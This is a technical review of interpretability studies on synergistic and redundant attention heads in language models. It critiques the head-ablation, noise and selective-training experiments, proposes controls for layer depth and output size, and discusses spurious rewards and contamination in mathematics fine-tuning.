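*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies PID to the text that language models write as they work through a problem. The sources are the current reasoning step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. For example, if the answer is $3x + 2y$, a step that calculates $3x$ and a step that calculates $2y$ have synergy, because determining the answer requires both.

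A decomposition needs many examples, so another language model writes up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, each with different numbers. A small text encoder turns the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into vectors. The method sorts each set of vectors into ten clusters and calculates the decomposition from how often the clusters occur together, using the BROJA definition of unique information. It labels a step repetitive if the step's redundancy with earlier steps clearly exceeds both its unique information and its synergy with them.

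On PRMBench, a collection of solutions with annotated errors, the decomposition identified redundant steps with 61.9 percent accuracy. Vector similarity reached 51.6 percent, and a measure of information gain reached 48.4 percent.

Fifty examples are very few for this calculation because the two sources have 100 possible combinations of clusters. If the examples were spread evenly and at random, about 30 of the 50 would have a combination that occurs only once. Such a combination always appears to determine the answer, which can create false synergy. In a test on one problem, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised the estimated synergy at the fourth step from 0.12 to 0.34 bits, although unique information remained the largest part.

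Halder and colleagues also count the repetitive steps in each solution. On grade-school mathematics problems, the average count had a rank correlation with solution length of 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Part of this correlation is expected, because a solution with more steps has more that could be repetitive. The proportion of repetitive steps would be a fairer measure.

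The count can be used to select training data. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of solutions with different amounts of repetition. Models trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter answers with similar accuracy. Choosing the shorter solution to each problem might work just as well, so selection by length would be a good baseline.

The vectors come from a separate encoder, so none of these scores measure synergy inside the model that did the reasoning. Two models that wrote the same text would get the same scores even if their attention heads had behaved differently.

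Riedl and Rosas conjecture that written reasoning lets a model combine information over many steps instead of in a single pass, so reasoning models should have less synergy in each pass than ordinary ones. This would connect the two levels. They propose to test it with the synergy–redundancy rank, but those scores add up to zero in every model, so they cannot show a difference in the overall amount of synergy. The test would need to measure synergy in bits and include a null model for persistence, since a model that reasons at length may also have activity that changes more slowly.

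## Whether disabling synergistic heads harms a model more

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues predict that damage to the synergistic core harms a model more than equal damage elsewhere. Synergistic information needs all its sources, so losing one destroys it, whereas redundant information survives in the remaining copies. The team tested this by disabling heads and adding noise to their weights, and disturbing the core had the largest effect in both tests. A second team found the same using a different ranking of heads. But none of these experiments compared synergistic heads with other heads in the same layers, so they do not show that synergy is the reason for the larger effect.

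### Why synergy should be fragile

Suppose a later part of a network needs one bit from two sources. If the bit is their XOR, losing either source destroys it completely, but if each source holds a copy, the bit is still fully available after one fails.

The equations of partial information decomposition give the loss for any system. An observer who loses the second source keeps $I_1 = R + U_1$ of the original $I_{12} = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$, so the loss is

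$$I_{12} - I_1 = U_2 + S.$$

| System | Both sources (bits) | First source only (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two private bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

Disabling a source removes its unique information as completely as it removes synergy. The loss is the same for the two private bits as for XOR, although on the intuitive reading the private bits have no synergy. For the AND gate, MMI attributes the whole loss to synergy, while Hi-Fi attributes 0.311 bits of it to unique information, but the total is the same. Greater harm from disabling a head would therefore suggest that the head carries information that other heads don't, but it wouldn't show that this information is synergistic.

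The core's score, persistent synergy under MMI, poorly predicts even this loss. Two unrelated heads, each with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8, score 1.474 bits, but if one fails, the other still provides half of that information.

Redundancy also protects information only while at least one copy remains. If four heads carry the same bit, the model loses it only when a researcher disables all four. An experiment that disables a quarter of a model's heads at once could remove every copy.

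Information measures alone don't show how much losing a signal will harm a model's behaviour, because the harm also depends on how later components read the signal and what replaces it. Suppose a model holds two copies of a bit. If the next component reads only the first copy, losing that copy reduces it to guessing, even though the second copy is intact. If the copies are instead written as +1 or −1 and the next component takes the sign of their sum, setting one copy to zero does no harm. Replacing it with an unrelated coin flip reduces accuracy to 75 percent, because half the time the two values cancel and the component has to guess.

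### Disabling heads in order of rank

In their first experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled attention heads in three models and experts in a fourth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They disabled more and more of these units, starting with those that had the highest synergy–redundancy ranks, and compared the results with disabling them in five random orders.

They measured the effect by how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For a response of $T$ tokens, the behaviour divergence is

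$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x} p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{\tilde p_t(x)},$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $x$ at step $t$, and $\tilde p_t(x)$ is the probability from the damaged model. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both models receive the text that the intact model wrote, so an early change of wording cannot compound into a different response.

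In all four models, disabling units in order of rank changed the probabilities more than disabling them in random order. The experiment did not test disabling the most redundant units first, so by itself it does not compare the two ends of the ranking.

The divergence also measures how much a model's output changes, not whether it gets worse. Suppose the intact model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.9 and "couch" 0.1, and the damaged model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.53 bits, although either word would do. If the two tokens are the right and wrong digits of a sum, the divergence is the same, but the damaged model gets half its answers wrong. Damage can also improve performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 whose removal raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on inputs chosen to show its effect. Urbina-Rodriguez and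 colleagues chose the divergence because many of their prompts, such as requests for stories, have no correct answer.

In the mixture-of-experts model, experts also differ in how often the router selects them. Disabling an expert that processes 30% of tokens changes more of the response than disabling one that processes 3%. A fair comparison would use random experts that the router selects as often as the synergistic ones.

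### Adding noise to the core

The second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 percent of heads, the redundant heads, or random heads. They added it to the weights that form each head's query, which helps determine where the head attends, and to the weights that write the head's output to the residual stream. For experts, they added it to all the weights.

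Noise in the core reduced accuracy much more than noise in random heads did, and noise in the redundant heads reduced it least. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the divergence, because the problems have right answers. The intermediate result for random heads adds little evidence, because a random quarter of the heads contains, on average, a quarter of the core, and should therefore have an intermediate effect if the core matters more than the rest.

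Noise is also not the same as lost information. Let $o$ be the vector a head produces, and let the noise added to each output weight have standard deviation $\sigma$. The error that the head then writes to a residual stream of width $d$ has a typical length of

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert o\rVert.$$

A head whose output vector is twice as long adds twice as much error, whatever information it carries, so even a useless head can damage the model. The paper does not state how large the noise was or whether the team scaled it to each head's weights. If core heads have longer outputs than redundant ones, the same noise would disturb the model more when applied to the core heads, even if synergy played no role.

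### A second team's ablations

Zhang and colleagues disabled heads by setting their query and output weights to zero, then measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In their main test, on Gemma 3 12B, they disabled heads cumulatively in three orders: most synergistic first, most redundant first, and random. Accuracy fell most when the synergistic heads were disabled first, moderately in the random order, and least when the redundant heads were disabled first.

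They report the same general pattern in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. This strengthens the finding considerably, because they ranked heads by the difference in bits instead of the difference in ranks, and removed heads instead of adding noise. Noise from long outputs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although removing a long output is a larger change than removing a short one.

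The Llama result is especially useful because synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the model's intermediate layers, so whether a head is in the middle or near the ends explains less of its ranking. But particular layers could still matter more than their neighbours, so a comparison within layers is still needed.

Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from this test to avoid disrupting how the model processes input and selects output. The exclusion may favour their conclusion. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed heads one at a time from the final layer of Qwen3-8B. Most removals made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K, but some cut it by about 60 percentage points. If the heads responsible rank as redundant, as late heads tend to, including the last layer could make disabling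 redundant heads first much more harmful.

#### Interventions on whole layers

Zhang and colleagues also disturbed one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$ to the residual stream and adds $\tilde\Delta_l$ after an intervention on an earlier layer $s$, the relative disturbance is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l\rVert}.$$

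They used four interventions:

- Skip the layer throughout.
- Skip it only while the model reads the prompt, then restore it while the model writes.
- Subtract the layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, and recompute only that later layer.
- Make the same subtraction, but count the effect only at later positions in the generated text.

The largest disturbances tended to come from the middle layers under all four interventions. The second intervention shows that these layers' outputs from processing the prompt still matter during the response, and the third shows that particular later layers depend directly on those outputs.

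None of the four uses synergy scores, so they are evidence for the importance of middle layers, not of synergistic heads. The size of a layer's contribution may also affect the result. If the residual stream has length 10, subtracting a contribution of length 3 changes the next layer's input more than subtracting one of length 1. Comparing the result with the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the disturbance depends on the contribution's content rather than its length.

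### Depth as a rival explanation

The model may need its middle layers for mathematics, and synergistic heads may happen to be in those layers. If so, any ranking that favours middle layers would select heads whose removal harms the model.

Experiments that remove whole layers without measuring synergy make this plausible. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially reduced its accuracy. Song and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy depends heavily on middle and deep layers, though not on a single central region. In Qwen3-8B, with one or four worked examples in the prompt, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) caused some of the largest drops, the worst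 exceeding 50 percentage points.

According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, removing early heads causes failures in the later heads that depend on them, while removing late heads has more local effects. If so, removing early heads should do the most harm, more than removing middle heads. The redundant periphery includes both early and late heads, so the small average effect of removing its heads could hide a large effect in one group and almost none in the other.

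The small effect of adding noise to the redundant heads is nevertheless some evidence for the ranking. It identifies many early heads that can be disturbed safely, which isn't obvious from depth alone because removing a model's first few layers is often disastrous. However, much of the damage from removing an early layer may come from losing its feed-forward block, and neither head experiment altered those blocks.

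### Three missing controls

#### Heads from the same layers

The most important missing control is to disable random sets of heads that have the same number of heads in each layer as the core. For example, if a core of 100 heads has 12 in layer 15, each random set should also have 12 in layer 15. If disabling the core harms the model more than disabling nearly any of these sets, the way the core's heads are distributed across layers cannot explain the difference.

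*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes experiments that disabled communities of connected heads, many of them involved in induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. In GPT-Neo, disabling random sets of the same size destroyed 63.5 percent of the measured effect, or 97.1 percent when the random heads also came from the same layers as the community. A community in that model could therefore look essential only because of its size and layers.

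Such a control is not always possible when the set of heads is large. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in each of 17 layers. Too few heads remained in those layers to form a separate control set, so the control shared 222 heads with the community. Disabling the control heads removed 90.5 percent of the effect.

The synergistic core could have the same problem. If the top 25 percent of heads were all in the middle half of the layers, they would fill half of each of those layers on average, leaving just enough heads for a control. If they were all in the middle third, they would fill three-quarters, leaving too few. Testing only the top 5 percent would avoid this.

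#### Heads with equally large outputs

A head that writes a long vector to the residual stream can affect later computation more than one that writes a short vector. To control for this, researchers could pair each core head with another head from its layer whose contribution has a similar average length after the output weights. Both teams calculate synergy from the length before those weights.

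Matching size is harder than it may seem. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, studied a smaller change than disabling a head. They removed the part of a head's output that points in the same direction as the vector the head copies from the current token. In one test, they trained a small model with eight random seeds to compare this removal with removal along a fixed arbitrary direction. The targeted removal lowered the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 0.0029 nats, while the arbitrary one made no detectable difference. In a direct comparison, the loss was 0.0040 nats lower with the targeted removal than with the arbitrary one.

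All conditions use the same starting weights and training text, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. Basavaraj and Kumar still point out that the two removals may differ in size, and that one removed direction changes with every token while the other is fixed. Comparing synergistic heads with ordinary ones requires controlling for more differences.

#### Rankings by simpler scores

Synergy should also predict harm better than scores that are easier to compute. It could be compared with rankings of heads by average output length, by how slowly their activity changes, by closeness to the middle layer, and by low redundancy alone. Slowly changing activity matters because it inflates persistent synergy under MMI. Low redundancy matters because the fragility argument already predicts that losing heads without copies is harmful. If disabling the least redundant heads did as much harm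 as disabling the core, the synergy half of the ranking would add nothing to the prediction.

Basavaraj and Kumar's other two checks apply here. The first tests whether a head's measured effect repeats, by estimating it on two separate sets of texts and correlating the results across heads. The correlation was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. If the reliability is 0.42 for the effect and, say, 0.9 for a synergy score, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.6. So a weak correlation between synergy and harm could be due to noisy measurements.

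They also checked whether a statistic exceeded a suitable baseline. Between 48 and 63 percent of the alignment they studied also appeared when they compared a head's output with vectors from earlier tokens, so about half of it was not specific to the current token. A time-shifted null model would provide a similar baseline for persistent synergy.

They also found that a statistic can predict the effect of an intervention in one model but not in another. The rank correlation between the raw alignment and the effect was 0.46 in GPT-2, −0.03 in Pythia-410M and 0.00 in Pythia-2.8B. Since results don't always carry over between models, the similar order of harm across several models in the two synergy studies gives their findings some support.

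Disabling many heads at once makes it hard to separate the scores. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) uses many small random sets instead. After a first pass with 256 sets of 32 heads, the study tested 1,024 sets of 8 heads to reduce the side effects of broad damage. With data like these, a regression could estimate each head's own contribution, then test whether synergy still predicts it once layer, output length and persistence are taken into account. (Joint effects, where two heads together do more than the sum of their separate effects, need a different analysis.)

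### Middle layers that models can do without

Research on making models more efficient seems to contradict the claim that the core is important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several such papers, including ShortGPT, which argues that many layers are redundant, and *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025). In this research, a layer is "redundant" if the model performs well without it, which differs from the information-theoretic meaning. A model may perform well without a layer because other layers carry the same information or because the layer contributes little.

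They reply that middle layers look dispensable only on tasks that need little integration of information. They expect the core's synergy to matter on harder tasks, such as mathematics.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the smaller models on responses written by the originals. Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks, but only 63 percent on tasks where it has to write an answer. Even full training on GSM8K math problems raised its accuracy only from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. A study that used only multiple-choice tests would have missed much of the damage.

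But these tests differ in more than the need for integration. Song and colleagues used the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which required the same knowledge however the answer was obtained. Only the first few layers were critical when they compared the probabilities of the given options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance when the model had to write its response.

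Writing may let the model combine more information step by step, which would fit the reply, but it also gives small errors more chances to accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal error on each token, it will complete a 100-token answer without one only 37 percent of the time. Accumulated errors could explain part of the gap without synergy, though not all of it, since Shrestha and colleagues found damage on the first token of arithmetic answers.

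Summarisation is harder to reconcile with the reply. A summary has to combine information from across an article, yet Shrestha and colleagues found that removing single layers usually did little harm on XSUM, a summarisation benchmark. Removing certain layers made models fail to close brackets in code. Anyone who classes summarising as a task with little integration and closing brackets as one with a lot would need to define integration without relying on which tasks fail when layers are removed.

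Some models can also lose many layers and still do mathematics. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, which writes by gradually filling in masked text, kept 94 percent of its GSM8K accuracy with eight layers skipped. It kept only 40 percent when the selection allowed consecutive layers. This may be because neighbouring layers can substitute for each other, so removing several in a row also removes the substitutes. Other models were less robust. With only four layers skipped, the share of GSM8K accuracy retained across the models ranged from 18 to 94 percent. The skipped layers were mostly in the first 40 to 60 percent of the network across the models in the study.

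These studies remove feed-forward blocks along with attention heads, so they cannot show whether synergistic heads matter. If the reply is correct, the extra divergence from disabling the core, compared with disabling other heads in the same layers, should grow as prompts require more integration. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could test this with their existing prompts, which they order from simple grammar to emotional and social situations.

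### Neurons chosen by task

Han and colleagues offer a useful comparison, because they chose neurons for their effect on a task and then disabled them on other tasks. They started with pairs of similar problems that have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron:

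$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ measures the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly only if it distinguishes the problems and the answer depends on it. Persistent synergy has no counterpart to the second factor.

The researchers disabled a neuron by replacing its activity on one problem with its activity on the alternative problem. This can mislead the model, and it did more damage than the usual methods, which substitute the neuron's mean activity or zero. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 percentage points with this replacement, compared with 6.2 using mean activity and 8.5 using zero. The damage to tasks outside language was below 1 point with all three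 methods, so language tasks were hurt much more whichever method was used.

The number of neurons disabled also mattered. Disabling the top 0.05 percent in the same model lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points across domains. Disabling the top 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Disabling many neurons at once makes specialised neurons look more general, which is a reason to be careful about conclusions from disabling a quarter of a model's heads.

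The design also comes close to a control for depth. Neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but were largely different neurons. Disabling those for formal reasoning cut accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points elsewhere, averaged over six models. Those layers therefore contain neurons with very different roles, and depth alone cannot explain which tasks suffer. (The contrast was weaker for social reasoning, where it was not statistically significant.)

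These results do not contradict a synergistic core, because neurons inside feed-forward blocks could specialise by domain while attention heads combine information for all domains. If the core serves integration in general, disabling it should impair language, formal, physical and social tasks that require integration, and should impair them more than disabling other heads from the same layers. If its heads matter mainly because they lie where the network processes mathematics, the extra damage should be concentrated in mathematics and related tasks.

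## Whether training only the synergistic heads works better

Disabling heads shows which ones a model already relies on, but not which ones can improve it when trained. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained half of a model's attention heads at a time and found that reinforcement learning worked best on the synergistic half. Under supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, the advantage over the redundant half is large compared with the variation between runs, but the experiment used one small model and one benchmark, and it did not compare heads at the same depth.

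### Training half the heads at a time

The team updated either the half of the heads with the highest synergy–redundancy ranks, the half with the lowest, or a random half in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already specialised for mathematics. The model has 28 layers of 12 heads, so each half contains 168 heads.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained on the MATH training problems with GRPO, which favours answers that score above their group's average. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with eight sampled answers per step, an effective batch size of 16 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. They trained each half five times, tested every run at six points from step 2,500 onwards, and kept each run's best MATH score.

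For supervised fine-tuning, they used OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested on MATH again.

| Comparison | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic better, $g \approx 1.4$, $p < 0.05$ | Not significant |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | Synergistic better, $g \approx 5.0$, $p < 0.001$ | Not significant |
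| Random half against redundant half | Not significant | Not significant |

The study compares the three halves only with each other, so it doesn't show that training the synergistic half works better than training every head or the whole model, as an engineer normally would.

### What five runs can show

Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical variation between runs and corrected for small samples:

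$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of runs in the comparison (10), and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. A $g$ of 5.0 means that the averages are about 5.5 standard deviations apart. That is an improvement of 1.1 percentage points if $s$ is 0.2 points, or 11 points if $s$ is 2. The paper's text gives the effect sizes but no accuracies, so it doesn't show how much the model improved at mathematics.

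With five runs per condition, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage over redundant heads is 2.5 to 7.5, which is good evidence of a real difference in this setup. The interval for the advantage over random heads is about 0 to 2.8, so the true advantage could be very small.

The synergistic half beat the redundant half by a wide margin, but the random half did not differ significantly from the redundant half. If an ordinary t-test produced the three results, the random runs must have varied more than twice as much as the others. Perhaps each run drew a new random half, and some halves were much better than others. If so, and if scores were normally distributed, about one random half in eight would beat the synergistic half's average.

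Choosing the best of six checkpoints can exaggerate the effect sizes. If checkpoint scores fluctuate randomly around the same level, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above that level, so a condition with larger fluctuations gains more from the choice. The best scores also vary less between runs than single scores do, which increases the effect size $g$. If the fluctuations were independent and caused all the variation, a true $g$ of 0.9 would appear as 1.4. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, so the exaggeration is smaller. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would avoid most of it.

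Testing from step 2,500 may also miss the period when the model learns most. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained the same model with GRPO on grade-school problems. Its MATH score rose from 56 to about 67 within 100 to 200 steps, and later checkpoints lost part of the gain. The problems in the synergy experiment were harder, so its timing may differ. A full learning curve would still show whether the synergistic half learns faster, reaches a higher peak or only declines less.

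### Does reinforcement learning generalise and supervised training memorise?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the results differ because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs the integration the core provides, while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. A model can store memorised facts anywhere, so it doesn't matter which heads are trained. Riedl and Rosas similarly conclude that synergistic representations may need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them, but they add no new experiment.

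The explanation relies on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), which tested models under changed rules and changed visual conditions, including in a navigation task. The synergy experiment instead trained and tested models on MATH problems. New problems of the same kind require some generalisation, but much less than a new set of rules. Chu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and found the supervised stage necessary to stabilise the answer format.

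Later work suggests that the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depends on the data and the type of test. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable. For models that process images as well as text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data and proposes filtering training examples to close the gap. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones that generalise.

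In the synergy experiment, the two methods used different problems, and only reinforcement learning trained on the model's own answers, which could matter a good deal. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model and filtered for quality changes only a small share of the weights, as reinforcement learning does. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, matching only the number of correct answers greatly improved supervised training. A fairer test of the explanation would use each method to train each half of the heads on the model's own correct answers to the same MATH problems.

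The claim that location doesn't matter in supervised training also conflicts with several findings. In the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Park and colleagues compared the circuits for hard mathematics problems before and after supervised fine-tuning and found many new heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. Disabling about ten of them sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. Zhao, Gong and colleagues, in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, updated only the middle of the network and outperformed standard LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, by up to 10.2 percent.

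The lack of a significant difference under supervised fine-tuning may therefore have a simpler cause, the small number of runs. With five runs per condition, a $g$ of up to about 1.3 is not significant. The synergistic half's advantage over random heads was 1.4 under reinforcement learning, so it could have been almost as large under supervised fine-tuning without reaching significance. An advantage of 5.0 over the redundant half would have been detected. Supervised training might also have changed this mathematics model's accuracy very little, whichever heads it updated.

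Learning a synergistic rule need not require reinforcement learning. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) studies parity, which is purely synergistic when the bits are fair and independent. A simple transformer can learn parity with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning if it writes out intermediate steps. When each step is rewarded, the transformer learns all the steps in a single reinforcement learning update.

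### Rewards that carry no information

Qwen2.5-Math models are unusual because their MATH scores improve even when the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

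| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The synergy experiment's 1.5B model also improved with all of these rewards, though more slowly when the reward was a coin flip. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

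Shao and colleagues think that training brings out a behavior the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they included code and 28.0 percent when they did not. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to more than 90 percent, even under uninformative rewards.

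A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 but fall only to 0.72, while a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

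This is one of three explanations in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that treats the question as open. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that stronger models of any family can benefit from random rewards, and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed training data. It also argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how certain the model is about its next token.

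The starting model and the prompt also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

Some of the gain may come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template greatly lowers the score of Qwen's base models, so the score before training probably understates their ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model when the latter has a few worked examples in its prompt.

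None of this accounts for the difference between the synergistic and redundant halves, since both had the same model, rewards and prompts, but it does change what the difference might mean. Training the synergistic heads may be a good way to strengthen a habit such as writing code, or to recover remembered answers, even if the model does not learn to combine information there. Repeating the experiment with coin-flip rewards would help to separate these possibilities. If the synergistic half kept its whole advantage, the advantage would not depend on learning which answers are right.

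MATH scores in this model can also rise after seemingly opposite changes. When Park and colleagues amplified by 30 percent a few heads that had emerged during GRPO, the untrained model's MATH score rose from 56 to 60. Halving the activity of the same heads instead raised it to 63, but lowered the score on AIME'24, a harder competition, from 13.3 to 3.3. A higher MATH score alone is therefore weak evidence that a change has improved reasoning in general.

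### Where reinforcement learning has the most effect

If the middle layers are the best place for reinforcement learning, the synergistic half could perform better just because it has more heads there. Several studies support this explanation, though they did not measure synergy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained one layer at a time and found that a single layer could achieve most of the gain from training the whole model, and sometimes more. The largest improvements came from particular middle layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO reorganised representations in Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly around layer 12 and left the early and late layers fairly stable. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a general-purpose model of the same size as the one in the synergy experiment.

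*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places the important changes somewhat later, in the middle-to-late layers of models that process images and text. Freezing the late layers during training substantially reduced the gains.

Which layers are best to train may depend on what training is allowed to change. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate versions of themselves that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Updating the weights of one layer worked at every depth they tested. Adding the same fixed vector to every token worked well in the early and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results in the late layers. They suggest that a fixed change needs later layers to turn it into different effects in different contexts, and a late layer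 has few layers after it.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors directly with reinforcement learning and found that a vector in a single layer improved the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for most choices of layer. No single-layer vector matched vectors in all the layers, except when the model always chose its most probable token.

Other results fit poorly with a special role for the middle layers. In *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), the 30 percent of layers with the strongest training signal under GRPO carried 35.7 percent of the total signal, only slightly more than an even share. The paper cites earlier work in which the top 30 percent carried more than 80 percent under supervised fine-tuning. On these figures, the choice of layers should matter more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found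 the reverse. However, the size of the signal is a poor guide to a layer's importance, because giving less capacity to the layers with the weakest signal still reduced test accuracy.

The two methods may change similar parts of the network. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that both concentrate their weight changes in the intermediate layers, although supervised training also changes the output layer considerably.

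The number of trained weights matters too. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) searched for the best weights to train within LoRA. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 99 percent of the selected weights were in the first five layers. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the selected weights beat random ones by 3 to 4 points when only 10,000 were trainable, but this advantage had largely disappeared at 100,000. Half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contain far more than 100,000 weights, so the synergistic half's large advantage over the redundant half is somewhat surprising. The redundant half may do worse because it lacks many of the middle-layer heads, rather than because the synergistic half contains the best individual heads.

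How well training only the synergistic heads works may depend largely on pre-training. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing layers from Qwen and Llama models showed the same few to be critical for mathematics before and after further training. If the synergistic half included more heads from these layers, training it could improve mathematical performance for reasons unrelated to synergy.

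### Separating synergy from depth

A direct test would vary depth and synergy independently. Researchers could divide the model's 28 layers into the middle 14 and the outer 14, and divide the heads in each layer into the six most synergistic and the six least. This gives four groups of 84 heads:

| Group | Layers | Heads trained in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Middle 14 | Six most synergistic |
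| B | Middle 14 | Six least synergistic |
| C | Outer 14 | Six most synergistic |
| D | Outer 14 | Six least synergistic |

If depth explains the original result, training middle-layer heads should help about equally whether the heads are more or less synergistic, and it should work better than training heads in other layers. If synergy matters at any depth, training the more synergistic heads should work better than training the less synergistic ones, both in the middle layers and elsewhere. If the more synergistic heads do better in the middle layers but not elsewhere, that would suggest that synergy matters only in the middle layers.

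In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six heads share each set of key and value weights, so the experiment should train only the query and output weights, which belong to individual heads. It should also tune the learning rate separately for each group of heads it compares, because a shared rate, like equal noise, could have more effect on heads with long output vectors.

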